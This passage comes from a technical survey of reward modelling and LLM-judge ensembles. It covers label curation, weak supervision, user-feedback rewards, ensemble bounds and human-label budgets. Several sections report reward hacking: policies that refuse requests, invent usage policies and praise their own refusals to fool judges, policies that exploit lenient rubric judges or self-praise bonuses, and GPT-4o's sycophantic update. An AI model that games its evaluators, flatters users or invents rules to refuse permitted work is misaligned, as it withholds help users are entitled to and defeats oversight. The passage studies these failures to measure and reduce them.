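More data helped only when it was curated. Adding 12 million uncurated comparisons did not improve the starting reward model. About 290,000 curated comparisons were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding more curated data kept improving the score, even though people would disagree with roughly one in seven of the labels kept. The largest gains came in the second stage, when most of the data was added.

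The main 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.7 on seven benchmarks, close to the 86.0 averaged by the LLM panel that had labelled its data. An experimental version that also learned from reversed labels averaged 88.6. It scored higher than the panel on five of the benchmarks, but lower on the two about correctness.

Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months, a modest human effort for a dataset of this size. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. That pace would give roughly 100,000 annotations, well below the stated ceiling of 500,000. Other projects now build on those judgements. For example, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) used one of the reward models to label preferences for training other models.

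### Weak labels from simple rules

Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) used a much cruder panel in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*. It consisted of rules that selected, for example, the longer response, the one with more numbers or the one with fewer offensive words. They combined these votes into weak labels with Snorkel, a software package that fits a label model to them. They then added the weak labels to different amounts of original data and trained small reward models.

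The weak labels agreed with the original ones 53% of the time on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human-labelled dialogue data, and 57% on UltraFeedback. They agreed 64% of the time on Argilla's version of UltraFeedback, and 68% on MT-Bench, a small set labelled mostly by graduate students. The MT-Bench figure comes from the data used to fit the label model, because the new comparisons had no original labels. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on held-out comparisons:

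| Dataset | Original labels | No weak labels | Best result (weak labels added) | All weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 59.5 | No gain | 52.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 7,236 | 56.1 | No gain | 51.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 2,895 | 53.8 | 54.7 (2,432) | 52.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 (1,051) | 51.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 4,838 | 64.3 | 64.7 (476) | 58.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 2,419 | 61.4 | 63.4 (1,890) | 58.6 |
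| UltraFeedback | 968 | 58.1 | 60.8 (2,106) | 58.8 |
| Argilla's version | 5,726 | 71.6 | 73.5 (692) | 65.6 |
| Argilla's version | 2,863 | 69.0 | 71.0 (323) | 65.3 |
| Argilla's version | 1,146 | 65.1 | 68.3 (453) | 64.5 |
| MT-Bench | 898 | 71.2 | 78.2 (16,622) | 76.0 |

On HH-RLHF, weak labels helped slightly with up to 2,895 human labels and only made results worse with 7,236 or more. Results on the two UltraFeedback versions improved at every size, but the original labels there came from GPT-4, so they provide little evidence about replacing people. MT-Bench improved most, although its test set had only 386 comparisons and the results varied by several points between similar settings. Hauptvogel and colleagues also chose the amount of weak data by test score, which inflates all the gains.

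The accuracy of the weak labels explains much of this pattern. If their errors were random and preferences nearly even, about 280 weak labels at 53% accuracy would match one original label. The 130,248 weak labels in the first row would then be worth about 460 original ones, yet they outnumber the 14,472 original labels nine to one during training. At 68% accuracy, eight weak labels would match one original, so MT-Bench's 24,160 weak labels would be worth about 3,000 original ones, more than three times the 898 it has.

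The label model's confidence was also a poor guide to which labels to trust. In the second row, it was at least 90% confident about 67,176 of 137,484 comparisons. If that confidence were justified, its overall accuracy would be at least 70%. It was overconfident probably because the rules overlap. Longer responses also tend to contain more numbers and a less varied vocabulary, and the label model counts that overlap as agreement.

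Better rules can make far better labels. Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 judging programs, selected the best with 500 labelled comparisons per dataset, and combined them with a label model. The programs averaged 78% accuracy on five datasets. The researchers then trained reward models on 20,000 comparisons labelled either by the programs or by GPT-4:

| Training data | Labels | Cost of labels | Accuracy on the same dataset | RewardBench |
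|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | $363.97 | 97.2% | 52.2% |
| Prometheus | Programs | $7.21 | 92.2% | 55.8% |
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | $296.37 | 90.2% | 57.5% |
| JudgeLM | Programs | $6.49 | 82.8% | 61.6% |

GPT-4 leads on the same dataset partly because it supplied the labels. The programs' lead on RewardBench is also weak evidence, since guessing would score 50%. The cost excludes the 500 labelled comparisons, which would cost at least $500 at Lambert's prices for human labels.

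### What the labels leave out

A hard label does not show how much annotators disagreed. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that a reward model trained on majority labels scored the two responses about as far apart when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed. Training a policy on those scores pushes it towards one side of a contested question as strongly as towards an answer that annotators agree on. For this reason, *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on the full split of votes.

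Some of that information is recoverable. In a study of how severe people consider online bullying, *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) found that calibrating a model trained on majority labels recovered most of the annotators' label distribution. A borderline comment resembles other comments with a different majority label, so the model can learn some uncertainty from majority labels alone. A team still needs the separate votes for some items to check the recovered distribution. Storing every vote is cheap and lets the team change the weights later without paying for the panel again.

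Soft labels don't help with an error that the whole panel makes. If all five judges prefer a confident but false response, the vote share and the hard label are both 1, and nothing in the training data marks the comparison as doubtful. The reward model may then extend the mistake to similar responses. Once a team discovers the error, it has to relabel the data and retrain the reward model. If a judge scores responses directly, the team can correct the error by changing the judge's instructions, provided the judge is able to follow them.

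Agreement is stronger evidence in mathematics, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) fine-tuned a policy, without a reward model, on those of its own solutions whose answers matched the consensus of other models. This raised the policy's score on MATH-500 by 4.5 points. Selecting solutions that matched the correct answers raised it by 5.5 points, and selecting those that matched the policy's own most common answer raised it by 1.5. The other models evidently didn't share many of the policy's recurring mistakes.

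### Feedback from users' conversations

Chatbot users also provide labels without annotators. Someone who writes "that's wrong, the date is 1867" has in effect judged the previous response. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such feedback in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Of 10,000 sampled follow-up messages, 82% expressed no opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

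An open LLM, gpt-oss-120b, sorted the follow-up messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. Peng and colleagues discarded most of the neutral ones. Because praise is so rare, they counted a relevant follow-up question as a sign of satisfaction, which is debatable, since people also ask follow-up questions when an answer is incomplete. This left 186,000 responses with a label y from 1 to 4. The reward model learns the probability that the label exceeds each level, and its score is the expected label:

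$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this score has a fixed scale and can be compared between prompts.

Peng and colleagues describe the result as comparable or superior to conventional reward models. The picture changes when the comparison includes the Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on the same base, Qwen3-8B:

| Accuracy | WildReward-8B | Best of eight older models | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
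|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 69.7% | 62.8% | 70.1% |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5% | 64.6% | 70.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% | 75.1% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% | 73.4% |

WildReward does well on the hard pairs, where the worse response looks more polished. Users who complain about well-presented wrong answers may supply the signal that many preference datasets lack. On the other benchmarks, the curated comparisons were clearly better.

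Users also complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b find these cases, and it corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. With the corrections, the reward model ranked a proper refusal higher in 90.4% of test pairs, compared with 28.5% without them. But it also ranked refusals too highly on harmless requests, where its accuracy at ranking the helpful answer above a refusal fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

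The variety of users seems to be an advantage. In datasets of equal size, feedback from ten times as many people produced better reward models. Some users will be careless, and a company can't supervise them as it would paid annotators. *Users as Annotators* (2025) addresses this problem for chatbots that show two responses side by side. It has two different models write the responses, estimates how attentive each user is from the pattern of their choices, and filters out the unreliable labels.

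## What happens when a policy is trained against the combined reward

A combined reward can agree with people on most responses and still train a bad policy. Its accuracy is an average over a test set, whereas training concentrates on the responses that score highest. Some of those are very good, but the panel overrates others. A wider search finds both better responses and responses that the panel overrates by more.

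Best-of-n is the simplest example. Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses to a prompt and an evaluator's errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors average zero and are independent of quality. The highest-scoring of 1,024 responses then scores about 4.6 above the mean on average, and half of that is error. The evaluator is unbiased on a response picked at random, but it overrates the highest-scoring one by about 2.3.

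### How far averaging limits the damage

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much a panel reduces this overstatement. They start from v, the variance of the panel's average error, which also determines the effective number of judgements. For J evaluators whose errors have a standard deviation of s and an average correlation of r, v = s²(1 + (J − 1)r)/J. If the scores have no constant offset and the search picks the best of K responses, then

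$$\text{expected overstatement} \le \sqrt{2\,v\,\log K}$$

The chosen response's error can't exceed the largest of the K errors, so the proof bounds that largest error. For any positive t, its expected value is at most (log K)/t + tv/2, which is smallest when t = √(2 log K / v). The proof also works for errors that aren't normal, as long as extreme errors are about as rare as they would be in a normal distribution.

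With s = 1 and K = 1,024, the results are:

| Panel | Variance v | Limit on overstatement | Typical overstatement | True quality of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 1.00 | 3.72 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Five, independent | 0.20 | 1.67 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Five, correlation 0.4 | 0.52 | 2.68 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Unlimited, correlation 0.4 | 0.40 | 2.35 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

The last two columns use the normal distributions from the opening example, in which a perfect evaluator would choose a response of quality 3.2. Five correlated evaluators are clearly better than one. Making those five independent would lower the limit by a further 1.0, while adding more similar evaluators would lower it by at most 0.3, however many were added.

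In this example, a wider search always finds a better response, though the gains shrink as the search widens. Real policies can get worse as training continues, so real errors must sometimes be more extreme than the example assumes, or more closely tied to low quality. For example, a judge might occasionally give full marks to a meaningless string.

### Why the panel's scores can't reveal a shared error

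Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can measure the error that all the evaluators share. Write each evaluator's score as the response's true quality q plus an error e. Now take any pattern h that varies between responses and averages zero, add it to the quality, and subtract it from every evaluator's error:

$$q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h)$$

If a panel gives flattering responses an extra half point, flattery may make them half a point better, or all the evaluators may overrate flattery. Both explanations fit the scores equally well, however many evaluators and responses there are. To tell them apart, a team needs information from outside the panel or an assumption about the errors, such as CARE's assumption that the strongest hidden factor is quality.

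Disagreement between evaluators is therefore a poor warning of reward hacking. If the evaluators are equally reliable and share a scale, their expected variance around the panel's mean is

$$\text{disagreement} = s^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-r)$$

For five evaluators with s = 1 and independent errors, disagreement is 0.8 and the variance of the average error is 0.2. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, disagreement falls to 0.16 and the variance of the average error rises to 0.84. The lower disagreement makes the combined reward look much more reliable, but a policy can exploit it far more easily. Subtracting disagreement from the reward penalises errors that averaging already reduces, but not errors that all the evaluators share.

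If a team measures the panel against a single noisy outside check, that check's noise appears in every evaluator's measured error and looks just like a shared mistake. Using two checks with unrelated errors solves this, because their noise cancels when the team multiplies the errors measured against one check by those measured against the other and averages the products. An exact answer key and a human rating might have unrelated errors, but two similar LLMs probably wouldn't.

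Afrin and Shihab tested panels of judges on maths problems with known answers. A small language model that solved about 3% of the problems per attempt wrote 32 answers to each. On 120 test problems, the plain mean of five judges' scores picked a correct answer 10.0% of the time, 2.8 points more than the average single judge. Perfect selection would have reached 36.7%. The other rules for combining scores reached between 7.5% and 10.8%, and none was clearly better than the mean.

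In an earlier comparison on 200 prompts, moving from one reward model to four reduced overstatement by a third, from 1.19 to 0.80, but reduced the loss of quality relative to the best available response by only a tenth, from 1.80 to 1.62. Both measures include the errors of another reward model, whose scores were used as the "true" quality. When overstatement falls, the choice of responses may not improve as much.

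### The first ensemble experiments

Most of the work on reward-model ensembles began with two studies from 2023, which reached rather different conclusions. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of people to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then trained much smaller reward models on those labels. In half of the experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Each ensemble had five members, which differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training data.

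The large reward model then scored the responses that the ensembles chose in best-of-n searches of up to 12,500 responses. With clean labels, all the ensembles avoided overoptimisation, in which the true score falls while the measured reward keeps rising. With noisy labels, averaging the rewards still led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not. Compared with the average single model, ensembles improved the final true score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to 75% with noisy ones.

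Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but didn't stop it until Coste and colleagues added a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced performance. These results may overstate the benefit of ensembles, because random label flips have no pattern that all the members could learn, and the large reward model lacks the inconsistencies of real people.

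Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels and looked more closely at why the members differ. They pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the preference data. This gave 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they diverged on responses that a search had selected. Two reward models with different pretraining chose different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

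For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers used the largest of these models to choose among up to 64 candidates, then measured how often the choice beat an ordinary response:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five models with different pretraining | 90.0% |

The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the combined reward models, so it may share some of their mistakes. A separate LLM judge that was not trained on that data detected more reward hacking after reinforcement learning. A team can therefore overestimate a policy's improvement if it checks the policy with a model trained on the same data as its reward models.

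Even when ensemble members were pretrained differently, they all shared some errors. About 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the helpfulness data contained a list. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble or any of three of its five members, policies produced lists in about half of their responses. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made errors easier to avoid. The members had learned similar associations from the same data and extrapolated them in the same direction when the policy's responses moved far from that data.

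Cautious rules beat the mean in Coste and colleagues' experiments, but Eisenstein and colleagues saw a slight advantage only with smaller models. Model size may explain the difference, since Coste and colleagues' main reward models had 44 million parameters.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains why shared errors survive reinforcement learning. As a team adds reward models from the same training process, the policy trained on their mean approaches the one that their long-run average reward would produce. The difference shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. The policy therefore approaches the ideal one if the long-run average is right, but keeps any bias that average has.

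The damage from a shared error depends strongly on λ, the penalty for drifting from the starting model. An error that looks harmless in a run with a high λ can dominate a run with a low one. In the earlier example, λ was 0.25 and a length bonus of 0.5 multiplied the odds of a long response by 7.4. The same bonus would multiply them by only 1.6 with λ at 1, but by 148 with λ at 0.1.

The theorem is less useful for judging a particular panel because its worst-case constant can be nearly a billion when rewards range from −5 to 5 and λ is 0.5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also didn't test ensembles experimentally.

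### Policies that fool LLM judges

There is little direct evidence about training against panels of large LLM judges. Recent experiments mostly train against one judge and use others to check the result, which at least shows whether the others would have caught problems the training judge missed.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated gpt-oss-120b's scores as the true scores and trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to imitate it. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained policies against each judge for up to 1,200 steps.

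All the judges that scored immediately led to severe reward hacking. A larger judge delayed it and allowed a higher peak, but didn't prevent it. A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary responses poorly predicted how policies trained against it would turn out. Policies trained against a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately failed, even though the judge's agreement was 87.8, where 100 is perfect. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had a lower agreement of 85.9, but policies trained against it earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120b.

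The Llama-3.1-8B policy had learned to get those high scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and adding a note praising its own refusal. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to include a warning about this trick didn't help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1 in the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

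Three judges would therefore have made the same mistake, so a majority vote would not have removed it. But the three were not very independent. The Qwen judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, and OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that written reasoning, policies trained against those judges no longer fooled gpt-oss-120b. A more varied panel might have caught the trick, but the experiment didn't test one.

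A different remedy is to have a model argue against each response. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains one policy to play both sides of a debate in front of a weaker judge that doesn't change during training. It measures reward hacking as a decline in the judge's ability to pick the right side. This approach puts the extra effort into exposing errors to one judge instead of adding judges that may miss the same errors.

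### Rubrics and what they leave out

A rubric can fail in two ways during training. The judge may credit criteria that a response doesn't meet, or the response may meet the criteria and still be poor. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish these failures in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI study. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B to check each criterion. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 evaluated the results but did not contribute to the reward.

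Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit, and measured how much of that credit the whole panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

| Judge used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
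| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of medical criteria, judged against the panel's majority. By the end, about two-thirds of the credit it gave for newly satisfied criteria was wrong. This is the selection effect again: the policy gains most from the criteria on which the judge is too generous. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

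The stronger judge made about a seventh as many exploitable mistakes, but of the same types. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and then sorted the descriptions. In 36% of cases the response met only part of the criterion, in 35% the judge gave credit for something the response had left unstated, and in 29% the judge accepted something merely related to the criterion. These proportions were almost the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Combining these two judges might therefore remove less error than combining two with different weaknesses, though they may make the same types of mistake on different responses.

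The researchers also found a warning sign that requires no outside judge. They had the policy write responses while it could see the rubric, then calculated how much less likely it would be to write them without seeing it. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, at about the point when the panel's scores peaked. Across the four main runs, its correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. A team could use this measure to decide when to stop training, but it can only detect a failure to follow the rubric.

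Part of the problem came from following the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the same three panel members to compare the starting model with the medical policy trained using GPT-OSS-120B. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they weren't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the starting model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

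The design of the rubrics is a likely explanation for the decline. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its performance on the penalty criteria fell slightly. Its answers became longer and contained more false claims. Adding judges wouldn't fix this if they all used the same rubric, because they would share the errors caused by its omissions. The comparison without the rubric also relied on LLMs, so human raters might find a larger or smaller decline.

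### Which mistakes a policy finds first

A judge can have many flaws that a policy never discovers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which one a policy will exploit first from two numbers, both measurable before training. One is how often the starting policy produces a pattern, and the other is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Their product, multiplied by the number of responses per step, is the pattern's exposure:

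$$\text{exposure} = N \times P(\text{policy produces the pattern}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it})$$

If 1% of the 256 responses in a step are a single bracket and the judge accepts 75% of those, the exposure is 1.92 rewarded responses per step. This was the lowest exposure at which a policy in the main experiments exploited anything.

Lyu and colleagues ran 36 of these experiments on maths problems, with seven judges that compared answers with a reference solution. In 12 of the experiments, the policy exploited a flaw. The first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 cases, but the one the judge accepted most often in only six. Blocking one pattern with a rule didn't always stop the exploitation. Exposure correctly predicted the next pattern in three of the four runs with such a rule.

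The policy exploited the combined reward only on hard problems. GRPO gives a passing response a large advantage when most others in its group fail. In a group of eight, an accepted trick has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only response to pass, but about 0.5 if six pass. Tricks may therefore be rewarded most on the problems that are hardest for humans to check.

The original policy used one of the 14 tricks in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so for these experiments the researchers added the tricks to its fine-tuning data to make them more common. A larger policy, or one trained for longer, might learn other tricks that nobody had thought to test.

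Based on the formula, a panel's benefit should depend on how often each judge accepts a pattern and whether the judges do so independently. If three judges each independently accept a pattern on 10% of problems, a majority accepts it on 2.8%, which reduces exposure by almost three-quarters. If each independently accepts it on 60% of problems, a majority accepts it on 65%, so voting slightly increases exposure. Requiring all three to agree would lower that to 22%. If the judges all accept the pattern on the same problems, no voting rule changes the exposure.

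Judge accuracy matters more when the mistakes are ordinary wrong answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school maths problems against judges that saw no reference solution. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, better judges tended to be fooled less deeply (a rank correlation of −0.69). With a 3-billion-parameter judge, acceptance of the smallest policy's held-out answers rose from 57% to 91% while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%.

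In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, general accuracy did not predict which judges a policy would exploit. The judges whose accuracy was measured scored 93% to 99% on the policy's ordinary answers, but those answers almost never included the strings that fooled them. Wang's policies mostly produced fluent solutions containing a mistake, such as adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31, and an ordinary accuracy test measures how well a judge catches those. Before training starts, a panel needs to be tested both on ordinary answers and on strings that might fool its judges.

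### Adding a flawed reward to a sound one

A sound evaluator doesn't necessarily protect a policy from a flawed one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by adding a deliberate bias to an LLM judge's score:

$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here b is 1 if a second judge finds a particular feature in the response and 0 otherwise. The researchers tested four features: certain words, a fixed format, a blessing, and praise of the response itself. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each bonus on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions.

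In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the clean score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on the clean score alone, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. The clean judge's score remained part of the reward throughout, but it didn't prevent this because the policy could easily increase its reward by adding praise.

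Policies discovered the bonus as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. Wang and colleagues found that discovery came sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good responses. Training on the clean score then makes the feature more common, and the bonus reinforces it further. The researchers chose these biases, so the experiment shows how such a failure develops but not how often real combinations of judges produce one.

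In 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's training had combined several reward signals, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

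OpenAI published no weights, but a simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward subtracts 1 point for a flattering response and the user-feedback reward adds 2, with weights that sum to 1. If user feedback has a weight of 0.2, flattery lowers the total by 0.4. At a weight of 0.4, it raises the total by 0.2. The sign changes at a weight of one-third, even if both evaluators' scores stay the same.

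OpenAI called this an early assessment, and user ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also included memory changes and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the new reward.

The checks before release failed for a similar reason. OpenAI's automated test results looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. That trial was a weak test of a reward based on user ratings, because people who enjoy flattery will favour it in both the ratings and the trial. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the user results. It later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns of this kind block a launch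 even when test results looked good.

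## How many human labels are still needed and where to spend them

A panel's scores can't reveal the errors that all its members share, so a team needs some checking labels however it built the reward. If the panel picks the better response in a share p of comparisons, measuring p to within a margin m with 95% confidence takes trusted labels on about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

randomly chosen comparisons. For a panel that is right about 80% of the time and a margin of 3 points, n is about 680. At Lambert's prices, those labels would cost from about $700 to more than $7,000. Halving the margin quadruples the number, but the size of the full dataset hardly matters.

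An overall accuracy of 80% could combine 90% on everyday questions with 50% on legal ones. Reporting each domain separately takes roughly 680 labels per domain, so ten domains take about 6,800. Repeating the check at five points in training takes about 34,000 in total, because the policy's responses change during training and the team can't simply reuse the first set.

Measuring the difference in accuracy between two panels takes fewer human labels if both panels judge the same comparisons. If 10% of the comparisons are judged correctly by exactly one panel, about 960 labels are enough to estimate the difference to within 2 percentage points. Separate samples would take about 3,100 labels for each panel.

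Errors in the human labels used to check a panel of evaluators distort its measured accuracy. If raters mislabel 10% of comparisons at random, a panel that is right 80% of the time appears to be right 74% of the time. A larger sample makes that estimate more precise but doesn't correct the bias.

### Correcting machine verdicts with a few labels

A small set of human labels can correct a large number of machine verdicts, using a technique called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a team wants to know how often people would accept its policy's responses. A panel judges 20,000 of them and accepts 82%. People then judge another 500, chosen at random, and accept 74%, while the panel accepts 80% of the same 500. The panel is about 6 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 76%. In symbols,

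$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - v_j)$$

where v is 1 if the panel accepts a response, y is 1 if a person does, N is the number of responses with only a machine verdict and n is the number with both. The correction removes the panel's average bias whatever caused it, including errors that every member shares.

The remaining uncertainty depends on how well the verdicts track the labels from one response to the next. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance when the machine verdicts have the best possible weight:

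$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 - c^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}\right)$$

Here σ²/n is the variance with human labels alone, and c is the correlation between verdict and label. With unlimited verdicts, the effective sample size grows by a factor of 1/(1 − c²):

| Correlation c | Growth in effective sample size | Labels that do the work of 680 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 620 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 510 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 350 |
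| 0.9 | 5.3 | 130 |

For yes-or-no scores, Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method that uses only the verdicts and labels can do better.

A high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee a useful correlation. If people accept 90% of responses and a judge accepts 90% at random, the two agree 82% of the time, but the correlation is zero, so the judge's verdicts save no human labels.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same variance to plan a study. If n* human labels would be enough without machines, a team with machine verdicts on N responses in total needs human labels on only

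$$n = \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{N/n^* - 1}{1-c^2}}$$

of them. With c² at 0.7 and a target of 200 labels, 2,000 verdicts reduce the requirement to 65 and 400 verdicts reduce it to about 92. It can't fall below 60, however many verdicts the team buys. The team has to estimate c² from a pilot study, and an optimistic pilot leads to a sample that is too small. The estimate remains unbiased in that case, because the team chose the responses at random, but its margin of error is wider than planned.

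Measuring the panel's own accuracy is harder, because a verdict alone doesn't show whether it is right. The team needs something that predicts the panel's mistakes, such as how much its members agree. In Kohli's figures for nine judges on MNLI, the correlation between unanimity and being right is only 0.29, so knowing which items were unanimous helps about as much as having 9% more labels.

A team can gain a little more by tolerating some bias. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate a model's failure rate together with how often the judge catches failures and raises false alarms. They keep the judge's two rates within ranges that the human labels make plausible. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when they analysed verdicts of different confidence separately. A 30% reduction is equivalent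 to about 43% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues also prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of labels needed. Let b be the share of the model's responses that are correct and a the share of the judge's verdicts that match the trusted labels. If 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, then c² ≤ 0.5, so the effective sample size at most doubles.

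A judge with fixed accuracy saves fewer human labels as the model it evaluates improves. For example, if a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, a judge that classifies 90% of each kind correctly rejects 90 wrong answers but also 90 right ones. Half of its rejections are mistakes, and it increases the effective sample size by a factor of only 1.6. If the model had given 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones, 90% of the judge's rejections would be correct and the factor would be 2.8.

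The theorem assumes that scores are yes or no, that the team samples responses at random, and that the correction is unbiased and does not use the content of the prompts. Comparing a with b also makes sense only if judging an answer is about as hard as giving one. If judging is much easier, the judge can be more accurate than the model, which raises the limit. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the labels needed by up to a factor of four.

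The measured savings were mostly smaller than the limit allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the factor stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for expert raters, it came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings on MMLU, but the factor stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. Judges have improved much since then, but so have the models they evaluate, and the limit depends on the gap between them.

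Without correction, a weak judge can rank the worse of two models higher. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and both models are right whenever the judge is right. The better model is also right on more of the questions the judge gets wrong, but the judge marks those correct answers as mistakes, so the better model gets the lower score.

The theorem applies to evaluation, which estimates one average. It doesn't directly limit how many human labels machine verdicts can save in training a reward model, which has to rank the responses to each prompt. Imperfect labels can be very useful for that ranking. Le and colleagues' student models, for example, learned to outperform the teachers that had labelled their data. But correcting an average from 82% to 76% doesn't identify which responses were overrated, so a policy could exploit the panel as before.

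### Why splitting labels among evaluators doesn't help

A team with 10,000 new preference labels might train five reward models on 2,000 each, hoping to get a panel with independent errors. If a model trained on n labels has an error variance of a/n, where a is a constant, the two options come out equal:

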